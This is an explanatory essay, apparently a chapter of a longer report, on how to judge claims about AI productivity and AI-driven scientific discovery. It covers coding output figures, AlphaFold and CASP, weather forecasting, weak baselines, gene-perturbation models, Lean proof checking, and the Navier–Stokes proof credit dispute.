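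Y = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

Here Y is the output of a stage, X is the work that arrives from the previous stage, and H is human effort. When X and H are both 1, Y is also 1. If X doubles and H stays the same, Y rises to only 1.21. Even with unlimited incoming code, Y can't exceed 1.26. The equal weights are only an illustration, but with any weights there is a limit to how far more code alone can raise Y.

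Demirer and colleagues also looked at four app marketplaces. New apps had become more common overall, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not increased in any of the four. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need more time to find them.

The 30% rise in releases could understate the productivity gain if each release now contains more improvements. It could overstate the gain if developers adopt AI just as they start a busy period, although similar tests on coding tools without AI were meant to detect that. The data also leave out software that companies build for their own use. Still, releases are closer than lines of code to what customers pay for, and releases rose far less.

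### What Anthropic's 90% figure shows

Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026. LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026) links the figure to Anthropic's S-1, the document a company files before it sells shares to the public. Anthropic has a reason to impress investors, but they can sue over false statements in such a filing. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) includes the standard notice that no regulator has judged its accuracy.

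If the 90% figure is right, it is strong evidence that Claude can write code that professional engineers accept for real products, which a benchmark can't establish. But the figure describes how people and Claude divide the work, and it is compatible with almost any change in productivity. If engineers still wrote as much code as before and Claude wrote the other 90%, the total would be ten times as large. If Claude only replaced code that engineers would have written anyway, the total would be the same, and the gain would be the time they saved minus the time they spent instructing and checking Claude.

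At the company that He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests labeled as AI-written rose from almost zero to about 90%, while output per developer roughly doubled, and AI may account for only part of that increase. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Says AI Now Writes 90% of Its Code* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a similar share for most teams in 2025 and put the productivity gain at roughly tenfold. Anthropic's engineers may well gain more than the developers in the study, since they have better models and know them well, but the 90% figure doesn't show that they do, and a tenfold gain would need separate evidence.

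The share also depends on which code the company counts. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* puts it above 80% for May 2026, lower than the 2025 figure. The May figure covers only code merged into Anthropic's products. According to The Decoder, Anthropic's leaders put the share above 90% when they included scripts and experimental code. In January, *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code* (Nolan, 2026) reported still higher figures from individual engineers. These figures don't form a trend, because they measure different things.

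Figures for the amount of code are even easier to misread. Anthropic reported that its engineers contributed 45 times as much code per day as in 2024, which TecStudio's *Claude já escreve 90% do código da Anthropic com produtividade 45x maior* (2026) presented as a 45-fold rise in productivity. In the previous quarter, the typical engineer had merged eight times as much code as in 2024, while the median research employee in an internal poll estimated a fourfold rise in output. Even that estimate, which is probably too high, was half the growth in code. In METR's first trial, developers using AI wrote 47% more code for each hour they had expected a task to take, but took longer to finish than they did without it.

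A productivity claim needs a measure of finished work, a count of all the hours and money spent on it, and an estimate of what people would have produced otherwise. METR's experience suggests that few engineers at Anthropic would agree to work without AI for a month. But the company could give each new model to randomly chosen teams a few weeks before the others, then compare the number of planned features each group finished, the defects found later, and the hours everyone spent, including on review. This would measure the gain over the previous model, not over working without AI, and Anthropic could repeat it with every release.

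## What scientific value means and how predictive models are tested for it

For *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 600 scientists, who reported that AI saves them nearly seven hours a week. The true saving may be smaller, since the developers in METR's first trial thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. But even an accurate figure wouldn't show that science is advancing faster. The scientists also reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses.

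A tool's scientific value is the reliable new knowledge it gives researchers beyond what they would have known without it. Accuracy alone isn't enough. A model that predicts harbor tides to the centimeter adds nothing if printed tide tables are just as good. Popularity is weak evidence of scientific value, because researchers may use a tool only for convenience. Commercial worth is a separate matter. Free software for studying a rare parasite could lead to discoveries, and a program that drafts grant applications could earn millions without adding to knowledge of nature.

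Four questions help to judge a predictive model:

1. Does it predict things that its developers could not have known when they built it?
2. Does it beat the best simple method?
3. Does it state its uncertainty correctly?
4. Does it let researchers learn something that they otherwise wouldn't?

Only the last question is directly about scientific value. It is also the hardest to answer, because nobody can observe what researchers would have learned without the tool.

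### Models that explain nothing and predictions that fail

A model can have scientific value, as defined here, without explaining anything, although some people disagree. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, gives the position of each atom but not the reason the protein takes that shape. Biologists have still used its predictions to work out structures that they had failed to solve for years.

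The lack of an explanation still makes a model's limits harder to predict. *How Science Works* (Highfield, 2026) quotes the computational scientist Peter Coveney, who points out that the parameters of a physics-based model represent some kind of mechanism, such as how efficiently an infection spreads. Researchers can compare such a parameter with other evidence and may be able to tell when it will stop being valid. They can't do this with the individual weights of a neural network, so they have to find the network's limits by testing it.

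A wrong prediction can also have scientific value. Suppose a model predicts that switching off a certain gene will kill a cancer cell, but the cell survives and researchers discover a backup gene that kept it alive. The prediction has some value if nobody would otherwise have tested the first gene, but not if the laboratory was about to test it anyway or if picking genes at random would have led to as many discoveries.

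Geneticists rely on the simple rule that the effect of changing two genes at once is the sum of their separate effects, because the rule's failures are informative. When the result differs clearly from the sum, the genes interact. *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines* (Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders, 2025) found 5,035 such interactions among 124,000 combinations of a gene pair and a third gene that the pair might affect.

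### Blind prediction in the CASP contest

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein can do. Finding the shape by experiment can take months or years, whereas the order of the amino acids is easy to read from a gene. By the early 1990s, several groups had reported success at predicting the shape from that order. *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* (Lupas, Pereira and colleagues, 2021) notes that some of these successes may have been "postdiction", because the predictors already knew the shapes.

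In 1994 a group led by John Moult of the University of Maryland started a contest that makes postdiction very difficult. CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, takes place every two years and works as follows:

1. Laboratories that are about to determine a structure give the organizers the amino acid sequence.
2. The organizers publish the sequence, and the entrants submit their predicted structures before a deadline.
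3. The laboratories complete their experiments and give the organizers the real structures.
4. Independent assessors compare the predictions with the real structures without knowing which team made which prediction.
5. The organizers publish the results and hold a conference.

According to CASP's *17th Community Wide Experiment on the Critical Assessment of Techniques* (2026), assessors can't compete in the part of the contest they judge.

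The main score, GDT-TS, measures how close the predicted positions are to the real ones. Assessors lay one structure over the other and calculate the share of amino acids that lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their true position (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a meter). The score is the average of the four percentages, so shares of 60%, 80%, 95% and 100% give a score of about 84. A prediction that scores around 20 is largely random, one that scores around 50 has the right overall shape, and one that scores above 95 is as accurate as a model built from experimental data.

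In the first contest, predictions for proteins unlike any with a known structure were essentially random. The best scores on hard proteins were still around 40 before 2018, when they rose above 60. In 2020 AlphaFold2, the second version of DeepMind's program, achieved a median of 92.4 across all its predictions. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) reports a median backbone error of 0.96 ångströms, which is less than the width of a carbon atom (about 1.4 ångströms). The next best method had a median error of 2.8 ångströms.

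AlphaFold2's results were so good that one assessor, Nick Grishin, said the team must either be "close to solving the folding problem" or have cheated. Lupas and colleagues, also assessors, suggested a further test. They had X-ray data on a protein from a microbe but had failed to work out its structure for almost a decade. X-ray data lack some of the information needed to reconstruct a structure, and researchers can fill the gap with a model that closely resembles the real protein. Nobody had solved this structure, so the AlphaFold2 team couldn't have known it in advance. AlphaFold2's prediction was good enough to solve the structure, while the other entries made poor starting points.

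### What AlphaFold's result did and did not establish

At CASP, AlphaFold2 predicted structures its developers had never seen, and did so far better than any other method. The episode with the X-ray data showed that it could also help biologists learn something new. *AlphaFold two years on* describes similar successes at other laboratories, where researchers used AlphaFold predictions to solve crystal structures after every model from the public database of known structures had failed.

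The result didn't show that AlphaFold could replace experiments. *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses* (Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues, 2023) compared 102 predictions with experimental maps of where a protein's electrons are. The predictions had an average correlation of 0.56 with the maps, compared with 0.86 for structures built from experimental data. In the parts AlphaFold predicted with at least moderate confidence, 20% of the side chains (the groups of atoms that branch off the backbone) differed substantially from the published structure, and 7% clearly contradicted the experimental data. Some disagreement is normal, since a protein can take slightly different shapes in different crystals. But between pairs of experimental structures of the same protein, the figures were only 6% and 2%.

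Predicting a protein's final shape is only part of understanding how it folds and works. Lupas and colleagues listed what AlphaFold2 did not predict, including the path a protein takes as it folds, how it moves and what it binds to. They still thought AlphaFold2 had solved the basic problem for most proteins, and dismissed as semantics the objection that a solution requires understanding.

Later contests have made the limits clearer. Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2026), in *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology*, report that predictions for single proteins hardly improved in 2024, probably because most already matched the experimental structures to within experimental error. Predictions for groups of proteins bound together had improved greatly in 2022. But deep learning was no better than traditional methods for RNA, a molecule related to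 DNA, and nearly all RNA predictions were poor unless a related structure was already known. Antibodies bound to their targets, which matter for drug development, were also hard to predict.

The contest that ended in November 2026 had a separate category for antibodies and similar immune complexes. A team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin came first in that category and several others, according to *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, a report by the Chinese news agency Xinhua (毛 and 杨, 2026). The team's system runs several prediction programs and selects the best result. The report gives the team's rank but not the accuracy of its predictions, so it doesn't show whether predictions of immune complexes are now good enough to rely on.

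### Weather forecasts and record heat

Weather forecasts are tested blind every day, because they can soon be compared with the actual weather. Physical models, which use the laws of physics to calculate how the atmosphere will change, also provide a strong existing method to compare AI models against. The best physical models need a supercomputer. An AI model learns from past weather and can produce a forecast in minutes on a single graphics chip.

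AI weather models now often have smaller average errors than physical models, but an average could hide failures in the rare events that matter most. Record heatwaves are an especially hard test for a model that learns from past weather. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier global study by Zhang and others in which AI models underestimated how often records would occur and how extreme they would be.

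Wessel and colleagues think that much of this result comes from an unfair comparison. The earlier study mainly tested AI models that give a single forecast and learn by minimizing squared error, which pushes their forecasts toward the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose a place has an equal chance of reaching 34°C or 42°C tomorrow, and its record is 40°C. The AI model will forecast 38°C, which is below the record even though there is a 50% chance of breaking it. One run of a physical model will show either 34°C or 42°C, so it will sometimes predict a record even if it is no better informed. A forecast that gives a 50% chance of a record is more useful than either of these single forecasts.

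Wessel and colleagues therefore compared systems that produce many possible forecasts. They tested two AI models, WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen, against the main European physical model on land temperatures in 2022, along with a simple statistical correction of the physical model, which is closer to what forecasting centers use in practice. For record heat three days ahead, WeatherNext 2 scored 24% better than the physical model on a standard measure of probability forecasts, WeatherGen 21% better and the statistical correction 14% better.

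The correction matters because the raw physical model is a rather weak baseline. Between 39% and 45% of the records were hotter than all of its forecasts, compared with 9–17% for WeatherNext 2 and 9–16% for the corrected physical model. On this measure, the physical model with a simple correction did as well as the AI model. However, the corrected model predicted too many records, while WeatherNext 2 predicted about the right number.

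The result also depends on which data the forecasts are tested against. Two widely used reconstructions of the weather in 2022 contain about 796,000 and 623,000 records, but only 317,000 appear in both. When Wessel and colleagues used the first reconstruction, the AI models did clearly better than the physical model. With the second, most of that advantage disappeared, and the physical model sometimes did better. The AI models did better again when tested against measurements from 5,778 weather stations, with WeatherNext 2 ahead by 10% at three days and 19% at three and a half.

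This is good evidence that AI models can forecast record heat at least as well as physical models, but it covers only one year and one variable. The AI models came out after 2022, so they were forecasting past weather, and the comparison is fair only if their training data excluded that year. The European center has also improved its physical model since then. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) examined extremes of wind, rain and air pressure as well as temperature, and found AI forecasts the most informative in most settings. Forecasting centers are beginning to combine AI and physical forecasts, which will test the AI models on future weather.

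Most AI weather models still need physical models to turn scattered observations into a complete picture of the current atmosphere, the starting point for the forecast.

### Data leakage and weak baselines

Developers test most scientific models on existing data they have set aside, rather than in a blind contest or against future events such as tomorrow's weather. Two common mistakes can make a model look better than it is in these tests. One is data leakage, which includes contamination as well as subtler hints about the test answers in the training data. The other is comparing the model with a weak baseline, an existing method that does worse than the best one available or that the researchers have not used properly.

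Suppose chemists build a model to predict whether a compound is poisonous and test it on 1,000 compounds. By accident, 400 of these are nearly identical to compounds in the training data. The model correctly classifies 95% of the near-copies and 60% of the rest, so its overall accuracy is 0.4 × 95 + 0.6 × 60 = 74%. The chemists report that it beats a coin toss by 24 points.

A coin toss is a weak baseline. If 65% of the compounds are harmless, labeling every compound harmless is right 65% of the time, and the model beats that by only 9 points. This lead is entirely due to leakage. On new compounds, the model scores 60%, 5 points worse than labeling them all harmless.

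Leakage is common. *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning* (McGreivy and Hakim, 2024) cites a review by Kapoor and Narayanan that gathered evidence from 17 fields on reproducibility problems in 294 articles, many due to leakage.

### Machine learning for fluid equations

McGreivy and Hakim looked for weak baselines in research on the equations that describe how fluids move. Standard computer methods can solve these equations approximately, and many researchers have tried to solve them faster with machine learning. McGreivy and Hakim found 82 articles that compared the speed of the two approaches, and machine learning was faster in 76 of them.

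They then checked whether each of the 76 articles followed two rules for a fair comparison. The methods must be compared at either equal accuracy or equal running time, and the standard method must be efficient. Breaking the first rule can make a new method look much faster than it is. Suppose a neural network takes one second to get an answer with an error of 5%, while a standard method takes 100 seconds to reach an error of 0.1% but only half a second to reach 5% on a coarser grid. The network is 100 times faster than the 100-second run, but at equal accuracy it is half as fast as the standard method.

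Sixty of the 76 articles (79%) broke at least one rule, including the two with the most citations. McGreivy and Hakim repeated ten of the comparisons with a better baseline, and the standard method did better in seven of them. One network had seemed 24 times faster than the standard method but was 10 times slower than a better standard method. Another was still faster, but by a factor of 7 instead of 1,000.

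They also found signs that researchers hide bad results. Their comparison group was 60 articles on a type of neural network already known to be slower than standard methods. Only 8% of these mentioned relative speed in the abstract, compared with 80% of the 76 articles that claimed to beat standard methods.

The two researchers judged the baselines themselves. For the ten repeats, they chose mainly well-known articles on simple problems, so seven out of ten may not be typical. But they gave articles the benefit of the doubt when unsure whether a rule had been broken, so 79% could be too low. Another 14 articles seemed to use strong baselines and still reported an advantage, though usually a smaller one.

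The search ended in April 2023, so the 79% figure doesn't describe current research. The review also left out weather, the fluid problem where AI has since done very well against physical models. The review's results are a good reason to distrust claims of huge speedups, but not to conclude that machine learning can't help with fluids.

### Predicting what happens when a gene changes

Biologists want to predict how a cell will respond when they switch genes on or off, because there are far too many combinations of genes to test in the laboratory. Several groups have trained large models, called foundation models, on data from millions of cells to do this. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues tested five of these models and two other deep learning models against very simple methods.

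For their first test, they used an experiment that had activated 100 single genes and 124 pairs in a line of human cancer cells. They trained the models on all the single genes and half of the pairs, and had them predict the other half. They did this five times with different random halves. One simple method just added the effects of the two single genes:

predicted activity = activity with A + activity with B − normal activity

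All seven models had substantially larger errors than this formula. The formula can't predict interactions between genes, so Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues tested that ability separately. None of the models found interactions better than a method that always predicted no change from normal.

In another test, the models had to predict the effect of changing genes that were left unchanged in the training data. None consistently did better than a simple linear model or the average effect of the gene changes in the training data. The best method was a linear model trained on experiments with another type of cell, which suggests that the right data mattered more than a complex design.

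Using the models badly could have produced these results, so Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues asked the models' developers to check their code. One model's developers sent a correction, but it made the results worse. The study used only four datasets, all from cancer cells, which some developers had deliberately left out of their training data. However, *Systema* tested three of the same models on ten datasets and also found that simple averages did about as well. Wong, Hill and Moccia reached a similar conclusion in *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness* (2025), working at the drug company Pfizer, which would have benefited from models that worked.

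Defenders of the models reply that the choice of measure matters. *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, a review of the field, notes that foundation models do better on some newer measures and that "the jury is still out". The objection is reasonable, since a biologist looking for the few genes that respond most strongly doesn't need a small average error across thousands of genes.

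Newer models have made some progress. In *A low-rank decoder bottleneck bounds reliability in foundation-model perturbation prediction*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested three versions of a recent design, each using information about the cells from a different foundation model, and compared each with a simple regression given the same inputs. Predictions were scored on how closely the predicted changes in gene activity matched the real pattern, with 1 meaning a perfect match and 0 meaning no relationship.

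| Foundation model | All new genes: full model | All new genes: regression | Unfamiliar responses: full model | Unfamiliar responses: regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tahoe-x1 | 0.438 | 0.398 | 0.140 | 0.159 |
| SE-600M | 0.374 | 0.377 | 0.093 | 0.148 |
| scGPT | 0.337 | 0.367 | 0.071 | 0.140 |

The version with Tahoe-x1 beat its regression by 0.04, so simple methods no longer always do at least as well. A good prediction would teach biologists the most when cells respond in a way unlike anything in the training data, but in those cases every version did worse than its regression, and none did well.

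Some developers now test their models against a harder baseline. For example, *PerturbNet predicts single-cell responses to unseen chemical and genetic perturbations* includes the linear model from Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues in its comparisons.

### Whether a model knows when it may be wrong

A model that is often wrong can still be useful if it indicates which of its predictions to trust. Its probabilities are calibrated if events it gives a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. But calibrated probabilities can still be uninformative. If it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't show which days are more likely to be wet.

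AlphaFold gives each amino acid in a protein a confidence score from 0 to 100. Terwilliger and colleagues compared these scores with the actual errors:

| AlphaFold's confidence | Median error (ångströms) | Errors above 2 ångströms |
|---|---|---|
| Above 90 | 0.6 | 10% |
| 80–90 | 1.1 | 22% |
| 70–80 | 1.5 | 33% |
| Below 70 | 3.5 | 77% |

The scores are informative, but even in the top group one amino acid in ten is badly misplaced. That error rate is acceptable to a biologist who wants the overall shape, but may be too high for a chemist designing a drug to fit a small pocket in the protein. Human proteins are a particular problem because only 36% of their amino acids are in the top group. *Calibrating AlphaFold confidence scores for interface quality* (Elofsson, Sagadinov and Viliuga, 2026) converts AlphaFold's scores for the places where proteins touch into probabilities that the prediction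 is good enough, which are easier to act on.

General-purpose AI agents seem to be much worse at judging their own predictions. *Dream-Folding-Bench* (Zheng et al., 2026) tested how well coding agents predict protein structures. According to an AI-written summary of the results, the agents did reasonably well when they had access to databases, but were barely better than chance at choosing between their own attempts.

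Zhang and colleagues found a simple way to estimate how much to trust a model's predictions about genes. They measure how far the predicted response is from the most similar response in the training data, and trust the prediction less when the distance is large. This distance correlated strongly with the model's accuracy (0.81 in magnitude, on average). A laboratory could use this method to avoid wasting experiments. But the method mostly selects predictions that resemble what biologists have already seen, so a laboratory that followed it strictly would make fewer discoveries, even though more of the predictions it tested would be correct.

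Physical and other mechanistic models can also have uncertainty that a single run doesn't show. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the British government relied partly on CovidSim, a simulation of how the virus spreads. Highfield reports that Coveney's team ran it thousands of times with different plausible values for its uncertain inputs. In one scenario, the death toll averaged almost double the figure from the single run in an influential report, and in rare cases it reached five to six times that figure. Just three inputs, including the effectiveness of social distancing, caused at least half of the variation.

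Coveney and Wouter Edeling have proposed a way to estimate how uncertainty in a neural network's weights affects some of its predictions. Highfield, who has written with Coveney, calls the method a step forward but notes that nobody has shown it can detect a chatbot's false statements.

Tests of accuracy and calibration can't establish whether two models measure the same underlying quantity, according to *What Do Learned Models Measure?* (2026). The paper compared two models that did about equally well on both. This limitation matters when scientists use a model as an instrument, for example to estimate something they can't observe directly.

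### Deciding in advance or exploring freely

McGreivy and Hakim recommend that researchers preregister their experiments by recording the hypothesis, the method and the standard for success before they see any results. Some journals go further and accept a paper based on its plan, so that researchers have no reason to hide a failure. Preregistration helps because false hypotheses can look true by luck. If a researcher tests 20 false hypotheses, and each has a 5% chance of looking true, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Readers who see only that result will overestimate the evidence for it.

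In *We need more science in the judgment of AI*, Lampa (2026) applies the same argument to people who judge a new model's abilities from something impressive they saw while trying it out. Without criteria set in advance, they adjust their expectations to whatever the model produces. For example, a computer game that a model writes in one attempt may mostly show that its training data contained many similar games.

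But strict plans would be a bad way to look for ideas. Researchers often don't know what a new tool is good for until they have tried it, and they can't plan for a question nobody has thought of yet. Lampa agrees that exploration is a good source of hypotheses, as long as nobody mistakes it for a test. Preregistration also isn't the only way to make a test fair. Lupas and colleagues suggested their unsolved protein midway through the 2020 contest, after seeing how well AlphaFold2 was doing, but the test was still convincing because the prediction had to fit data that could have contradicted it.

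Researchers can explore freely while building a model, then commit to the model and the standard for success before testing it on new data. In CASP, for example, entrants may try anything before the deadline but can't change their predictions afterwards.

Exploration also creates work, because someone has to test the hypotheses that AI produces. Scientists already report having more hypotheses than they can handle. If a model makes hypotheses easy to generate but experiments stay expensive, a reliable way to reject bad ones may be more valuable than generating more.

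### Promises about curing disease

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in a 2025 television interview that AI might help end all disease within about a decade. Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote in 2024 that powerful AI could compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10. Some scientists are unconvinced, according to The Information's *Why Scientists See AI Leaders as False Prophets*.

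These are forecasts, so no present result can prove or refute them. But every new drug has to pass a series of tests, and a claim about AI can be compared with the stage it has reached:

| Stage | What researchers need to find out |
|---|---|
| Choosing a target | Whether changing a certain protein or process would affect the disease |
| Laboratory and animal tests | Whether a candidate drug does this and seems safe enough to try in people |
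| Phase 1 trial | Which doses people tolerate, usually with a few dozen volunteers |
| Phase 2 trial | Whether the drug seems to help, usually with up to a few hundred patients |
| Phase 3 trial | Whether it works better than a placebo or the existing treatment, usually with hundreds or thousands of patients |
| Regulatory review | Whether the benefits outweigh the risks |
| Use after approval | Whether rare or slow side effects appear |

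AlphaFold mainly helps with the first two stages. A protein's structure can suggest where a drug might attach, but not whether blocking that protein will make patients better. Even predicting how a drug attaches is difficult. In the 2024 CASP contest, AI predictions were better than those of traditional methods but often less accurate than experiments, even though the examples were relatively easy.

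How much AI speeds up medicine depends on whether it improves the drugs or only produces more of them. Suppose 60% of drugs pass phase 1, 30% of those pass phase 2, and 60% of those pass phase 3. About 11% of the drugs that enter trials then succeed (0.6 × 0.3 × 0.6). If better targets from AI doubled the phase 2 pass rate, about 22% would succeed, and patients would get twice as many new treatments from the same number of phase 1 trials. If AI instead supplied ten times as many candidates of the same quality, about 89% would still fail, and hospitals would need ten times as many volunteers to test them.

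Better predictions also can't remove all the waiting. A trial testing whether a cancer drug helps people live five years longer has to follow patients for years, unless researchers find an earlier sign that reliably predicts survival. AI might help find such a sign, but researchers would first have to check it against how long patients lived.

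## How a claimed discovery is judged

Mathematics is a good field in which to see how people judge a claim that AI has made a discovery, because a computer can check some proofs in less than a day, while it can take a decade to find out whether a new drug helps patients. Announcements of AI discoveries tend to merge four questions: whether the result is correct, whether it is new, how much of the work the AI did, and whether the result matters.

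A result can be correct and entirely the claimant's own work without being both new and important. A student who proves without help that there are infinitely many prime numbers has a correct proof, but Euclid published one more than two thousand years ago. A computer that multiplies 4,817 by 3,926 without help correctly gets 18,911,542. Perhaps nobody has written that equation down before, but the result is unimportant.

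### Ten Erdős problems that already had solutions

The mathematician Paul Erdős posed hundreds of problems that others have worked on for decades. Thomas Bloom, now at the University of Manchester, found it hard to keep track of which problems people had solved and which they had forgotten. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that in early 2023 Bloom decided to gather as many as possible into a list, which became the website erdosproblems.com.

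On October 12, 2025, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI posted that GPT-5 Pro was "superhuman at literature search" because it had located a twenty-year-old solution to Erdős problem 339. According to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*, the mathematician Mark Sellke followed up with ten problems "listed as open" and partial progress on 11 others. Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, then announced in a post he later deleted that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems".

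Bloom called Weil's claim "a dramatic misrepresentation", because GPT-5 had only found papers that already solved the problems. The Decoder explains that "open" on the site means that Bloom doesn't know of a solution. The claim was therefore wrong about whether the solutions were new and about what the AI had contributed, although nobody disputed that the solutions were correct.

The search was still valuable, because Bloom knows the subject well and had missed these papers. A paper can solve a problem in passing, or in the vocabulary of another field, without mentioning Erdős. Until someone notices, mathematicians may spend months on a question that already has an answer.

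Some critics concluded too much from the mistake. In *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check*, Olson (2025) wrote that the model had "simply scraped answers off the internet and regurgitated them as its own", and that OpenAI's path to superintelligence was looking "ever fuzzier". But Bubeck's first post had said plainly that the solution was old. The false claim of originality came from Weil, an executive, and although it is a reason to distrust him, it doesn't show what the model can't do.

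The dismissal was soon out of date. In the following months, AI tools helped change the status of about 100 Erdős problems to solved, according to a page started by the mathematician Terence Tao. Most of this help was again literature search, but in many cases a model combined known theorems itself. Physics World reports that someone named Price solved problem 1196 by directly prompting a language model. According to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), Erdős problems were among the first open mathematics problems that AI solved. Epoch AI now has a benchmark of 68 significant Erdős problems, chosen by Bloom, who had corrected Weil, from those still open in August 2026.

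Nobody can prove that a solution is new, because an earlier one may be in a journal that nobody has checked. A model may also reproduce a solution from its training data without citing it, which is a form of contamination. The best available check is for experts to search the literature, and the Erdős episode suggests that they should have an AI search it too.

### What a proof checker can and can't check

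Human referees sometimes miss errors in long proofs. Lean, a programming language for mathematics, lets a computer do much of the checking. The author writes both the theorem and the proof as code. Lean's kernel, a small core program, checks that each step follows by fixed rules from definitions, axioms or earlier results, and rejects the proof if any step fails.

One example is the theorem that the sum of two even numbers is even. A number is even if it equals 2 times some whole number, so the two numbers can be written as 2k and 2m. Their sum is 2k + 2m, which equals 2(k + m). For Lean's kernel to accept the proof, the author has to supply the whole number k + m and show that 2k + 2m equals 2(k + m), even though a human reader would accept "obviously" for this step.

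Lean can't check whether the theorem in the code is the one the author announced. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a mathematics blog, illustrates this with Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. The post gives two lines of code that seem to state the same theorem for all "natural numbers". But in Lean the natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement in the code is false.

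That mistake is fairly harmless, because Lean would reject any attempt to prove a false statement. A mistake that makes the theorem too easy is more dangerous. If the author accidentally required n to be both larger and smaller than 3, no such n would exist. Lean would then accept a very short proof, which would show nothing about Fermat's equation.

An expert can spot such mistakes in a two-line statement, but some statements depend on thousands of lines of definitions. The company Axiom has announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the building blocks of symmetry. About 5,600 lines of AI-written code define the objects in the theorem, and Xena's author hasn't met anyone who claims to have checked all the important definitions. The best evidence that the definitions are right is that Axiom's system proved the theorem, since a wrong entry in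 the list would probably have made it false.

Someone other than the author also has to run the code. Anthropic's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem was 13 million lines long. The blog's author ran out of computer memory and could check it only after Anthropic lent them a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. The person checking also needs to make sure that the code doesn't assume the result or leave a step unproved. Lean itself has had at least one bug that could let a false proof through.

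These checks matter because AI companies now publish proofs faster than people can read them. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, fewer than half of them with Lean code. It has retracted three of the papers without code, less than 1% of them, because of a sign error. That rate could rise as more people read the papers.

Of 290 results that came with Lean code, about 38, or one in eight, had code that didn't state the paper's main theorem. The presence of Lean code therefore doesn't guarantee that a computer has checked the main result. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only the paper's Corollary 5.4. OpenAI never said that the code covered more than that.

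### The Navier–Stokes proof and the dispute over credit

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water and air move. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for settling whether a smooth flow always stays smooth, or whether some point in the fluid can reach infinite speed in a finite time, which mathematicians call blowup. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI published a proof that blowup can happen, even if the fluid starts at rest and the outside force acting on it is smooth.

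The official problem lists four statements, and a proof of any one would settle it. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* reports that OpenAI proved the third and fourth, which allow an outside force. The proof passed Lean's check, and OpenAI published the code so that anyone can repeat the check. On November 20, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University released a proof of a stronger result, blowup with no outside force, which also passed Lean's check.

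Credit for the first proof is harder to assign. Its basic method comes from two mathematicians in Madrid, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. As Tao (2026) describes it, they start with a flow and add a small, rapidly varying wave in one place. The slower motion of the flow amplifies this wave exponentially until the wave dominates, and then they add a still smaller and faster one. Repeating this without end produces a blowup. Each layer needs only a smooth force, but the total force in Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's work was too rough to meet the prize's conditions. The AI-assisted teams found a way to make it smooth.

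Nobody seems to dispute this debt. In Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, calls Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of the story. Buckmaster thinks Martínez-Zoroa deserves a Fields Medal, one of the highest honors in mathematics.

The dispute is between Buckmaster and OpenAI. Buckmaster and Alpöge had been using several companies' models, including OpenAI's, on related equations. By August 22 they had a Lean-checked proof of blowup with a smooth force for the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction. According to OpenAI's account, quoted by Willison, the company heard rumors on September 1 that two Millennium Prize problems had been solved, and set its new internal model to work on all the open ones. OpenAI says its agents had the Navier–Stokes proof on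 September 5, after 88 hours, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write it in Lean.

Buckmaster had put drafts into OpenAI's coding tool and suspected that the company's model had benefited from them. Buckmaster says that OpenAI denied that the model looked up users' data, but didn't answer a question about training. OpenAI has since denied seeing the work. Buckmaster does not claim to know what happened, but points out that almost nobody else was trying the approach with an outside force. The model could instead have found the approach in Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's papers, which were public. Outsiders can't decide between these explanations without OpenAI's records, since the Lean code doesn't show where an idea came from.

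Even if the model never saw the drafts, the rumor was useful to OpenAI. Someone who hears that a rival has solved a famous problem learns that current tools can probably solve it, so spending several million dollars on an attempt may be worthwhile.

OpenAI says it will not claim the prize. But Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) points to a problem for other scientists, who now have to ask whether they can safely use a company's tools on unpublished work if that company might compete with them.

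### An outside committee examines the Yang–Mills proof

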